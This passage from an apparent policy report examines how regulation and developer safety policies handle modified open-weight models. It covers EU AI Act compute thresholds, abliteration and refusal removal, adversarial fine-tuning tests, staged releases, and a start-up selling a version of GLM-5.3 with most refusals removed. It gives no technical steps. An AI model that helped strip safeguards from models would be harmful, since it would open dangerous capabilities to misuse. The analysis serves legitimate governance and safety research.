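Neither change is likely to come close to the compute threshold. Abliteration involves no further training. O'Brien and colleagues would have needed about 600 times as much biology training to reach a third of the computing in their original run. At the $4.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, $1 million buys roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, even if each chip runs continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about a quarter of the substitute threshold for a model with systemic risk.

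The Commission had a practical reason to set a high threshold. A spokesperson noted that many European businesses do not develop general-purpose models, according to The Stack. A low threshold would burden companies that fine-tune a model to answer customers' questions. But the start-up in METR's example would probably fall below a high threshold too, even though its small training run might add the kind of knowledge that matters for threat assessment.

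Slaughter and May, another law firm, calls the one-third criterion "indicative", which may leave the Commission room to treat a smaller change as significant. A modifier who became the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to meet all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For other models, the duties cover only the modification. The original developer can't become the provider of a new model by fine-tuning its own model later, because the Commission treats such training as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

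Hacker and Holweg propose a different test in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). They would classify jailbreaking and related changes, heavy fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial, and retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Their test would cover refusal removal, which the compute threshold misses, but might overlook a small amount of training on crucial material. It would also be hard to enforce against thousands of anonymous people using automated tools.

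The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable models. Under the code, the European Commission asks them for a safety framework and a model report, and a developer could use the report to publish tests of modified versions. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) examined the code's third draft and found that much of it assumed the developer would stay in control of the model. For example, measures to protect unreleased weights from theft no longer help once the developer publishes them. The final code may differ from that draft.

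The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models and prepare to act as they improved. California's SB 53 requires leading developers to disclose how they manage risk. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about severe misuse and seldom prescribed technical measures. CAISI's published tests of Kimi K3 did not include a version that had been trained further.

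### What developers promise and report

Zhang reviewed the safety policies that 12 leading developers had published by April 2026. Some describe the attacker in detail. Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. G42's includes fine-tuning and the use of tools among the methods to consider. Under Microsoft's, testers should account for the resources that real attackers would have. But the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular attacker for CBRN weapons or cyber attacks. Most of the detailed policies come from developers of closed models, and Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing comparable.

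Few open-weight developers have reported testing modified versions of their models. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for the most popular model family from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released models in 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could do by tampering with its model. Others may have run such tests without publishing them, and the survey ended in October 2025.

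Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the nine families without a reported test. In their 2026 framework, Z.AI and Concordia AI now say that worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before release. They recommend full publication only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and any uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned version. Models with a higher but tolerable risk would get a restricted or staged release, and the developer would suspend release of any model that crossed a red line.

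Selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 first. Z.AI then gave more people access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This staged release gave the testers time to find problems, but it couldn't prevent people from modifying the model afterwards. By September, a start-up was selling a version with most of the refusals removed.

Tse and colleagues also want open-weight models to face lower capability thresholds than closed ones. This is a reasonable allowance for additions that nobody can predict, such as a start-up's private data. But a developer that has already tested a modified version should compare that version's score with the original threshold, because lowering the threshold for the same modification would count the risk twice.

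### Compute and refusal rates as measures of risk

Compute thresholds are a rough guide to how capable a new general-purpose model will be, because developers have usually needed more computing to train better models, but they are a poor guide to how capable it may become afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of this gap, describes regimes that impose duties according to the computing used to train a model, but none that impose them according to the computing used to run it. Yet Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent with little computing, mostly by running it repeatedly. *Beyond Training* also cites research that lists fine-tuning a smaller existing model as one way to reach leading capabilities while staying below a threshold.

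Specialised models are also difficult to assess by training compute. The protein model ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's automatic threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it based on its capabilities. The EU AI Act allows such designations, so the EU does not rely on compute alone for original models.

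A separate limit on training after release would help only with very large modifications. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, one of which would ban post-training above 10²³ operations. The biology training by O'Brien and colleagues took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight for each token, so the limit would allow nearly 8,000 times as much. A limit low enough to catch such a run would also catch a great deal of harmless fine-tuning.

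Refusal rates can help assess casual misuse, because they show how much resistance an ordinary user of the released version will meet. But they rank Models A and B wrongly for anyone who downloads a version without refusals, and they don't measure what capability a funded group could add. A developer could even improve its refusal rate through further training while leaving all the model's dangerous knowledge in the published weights.
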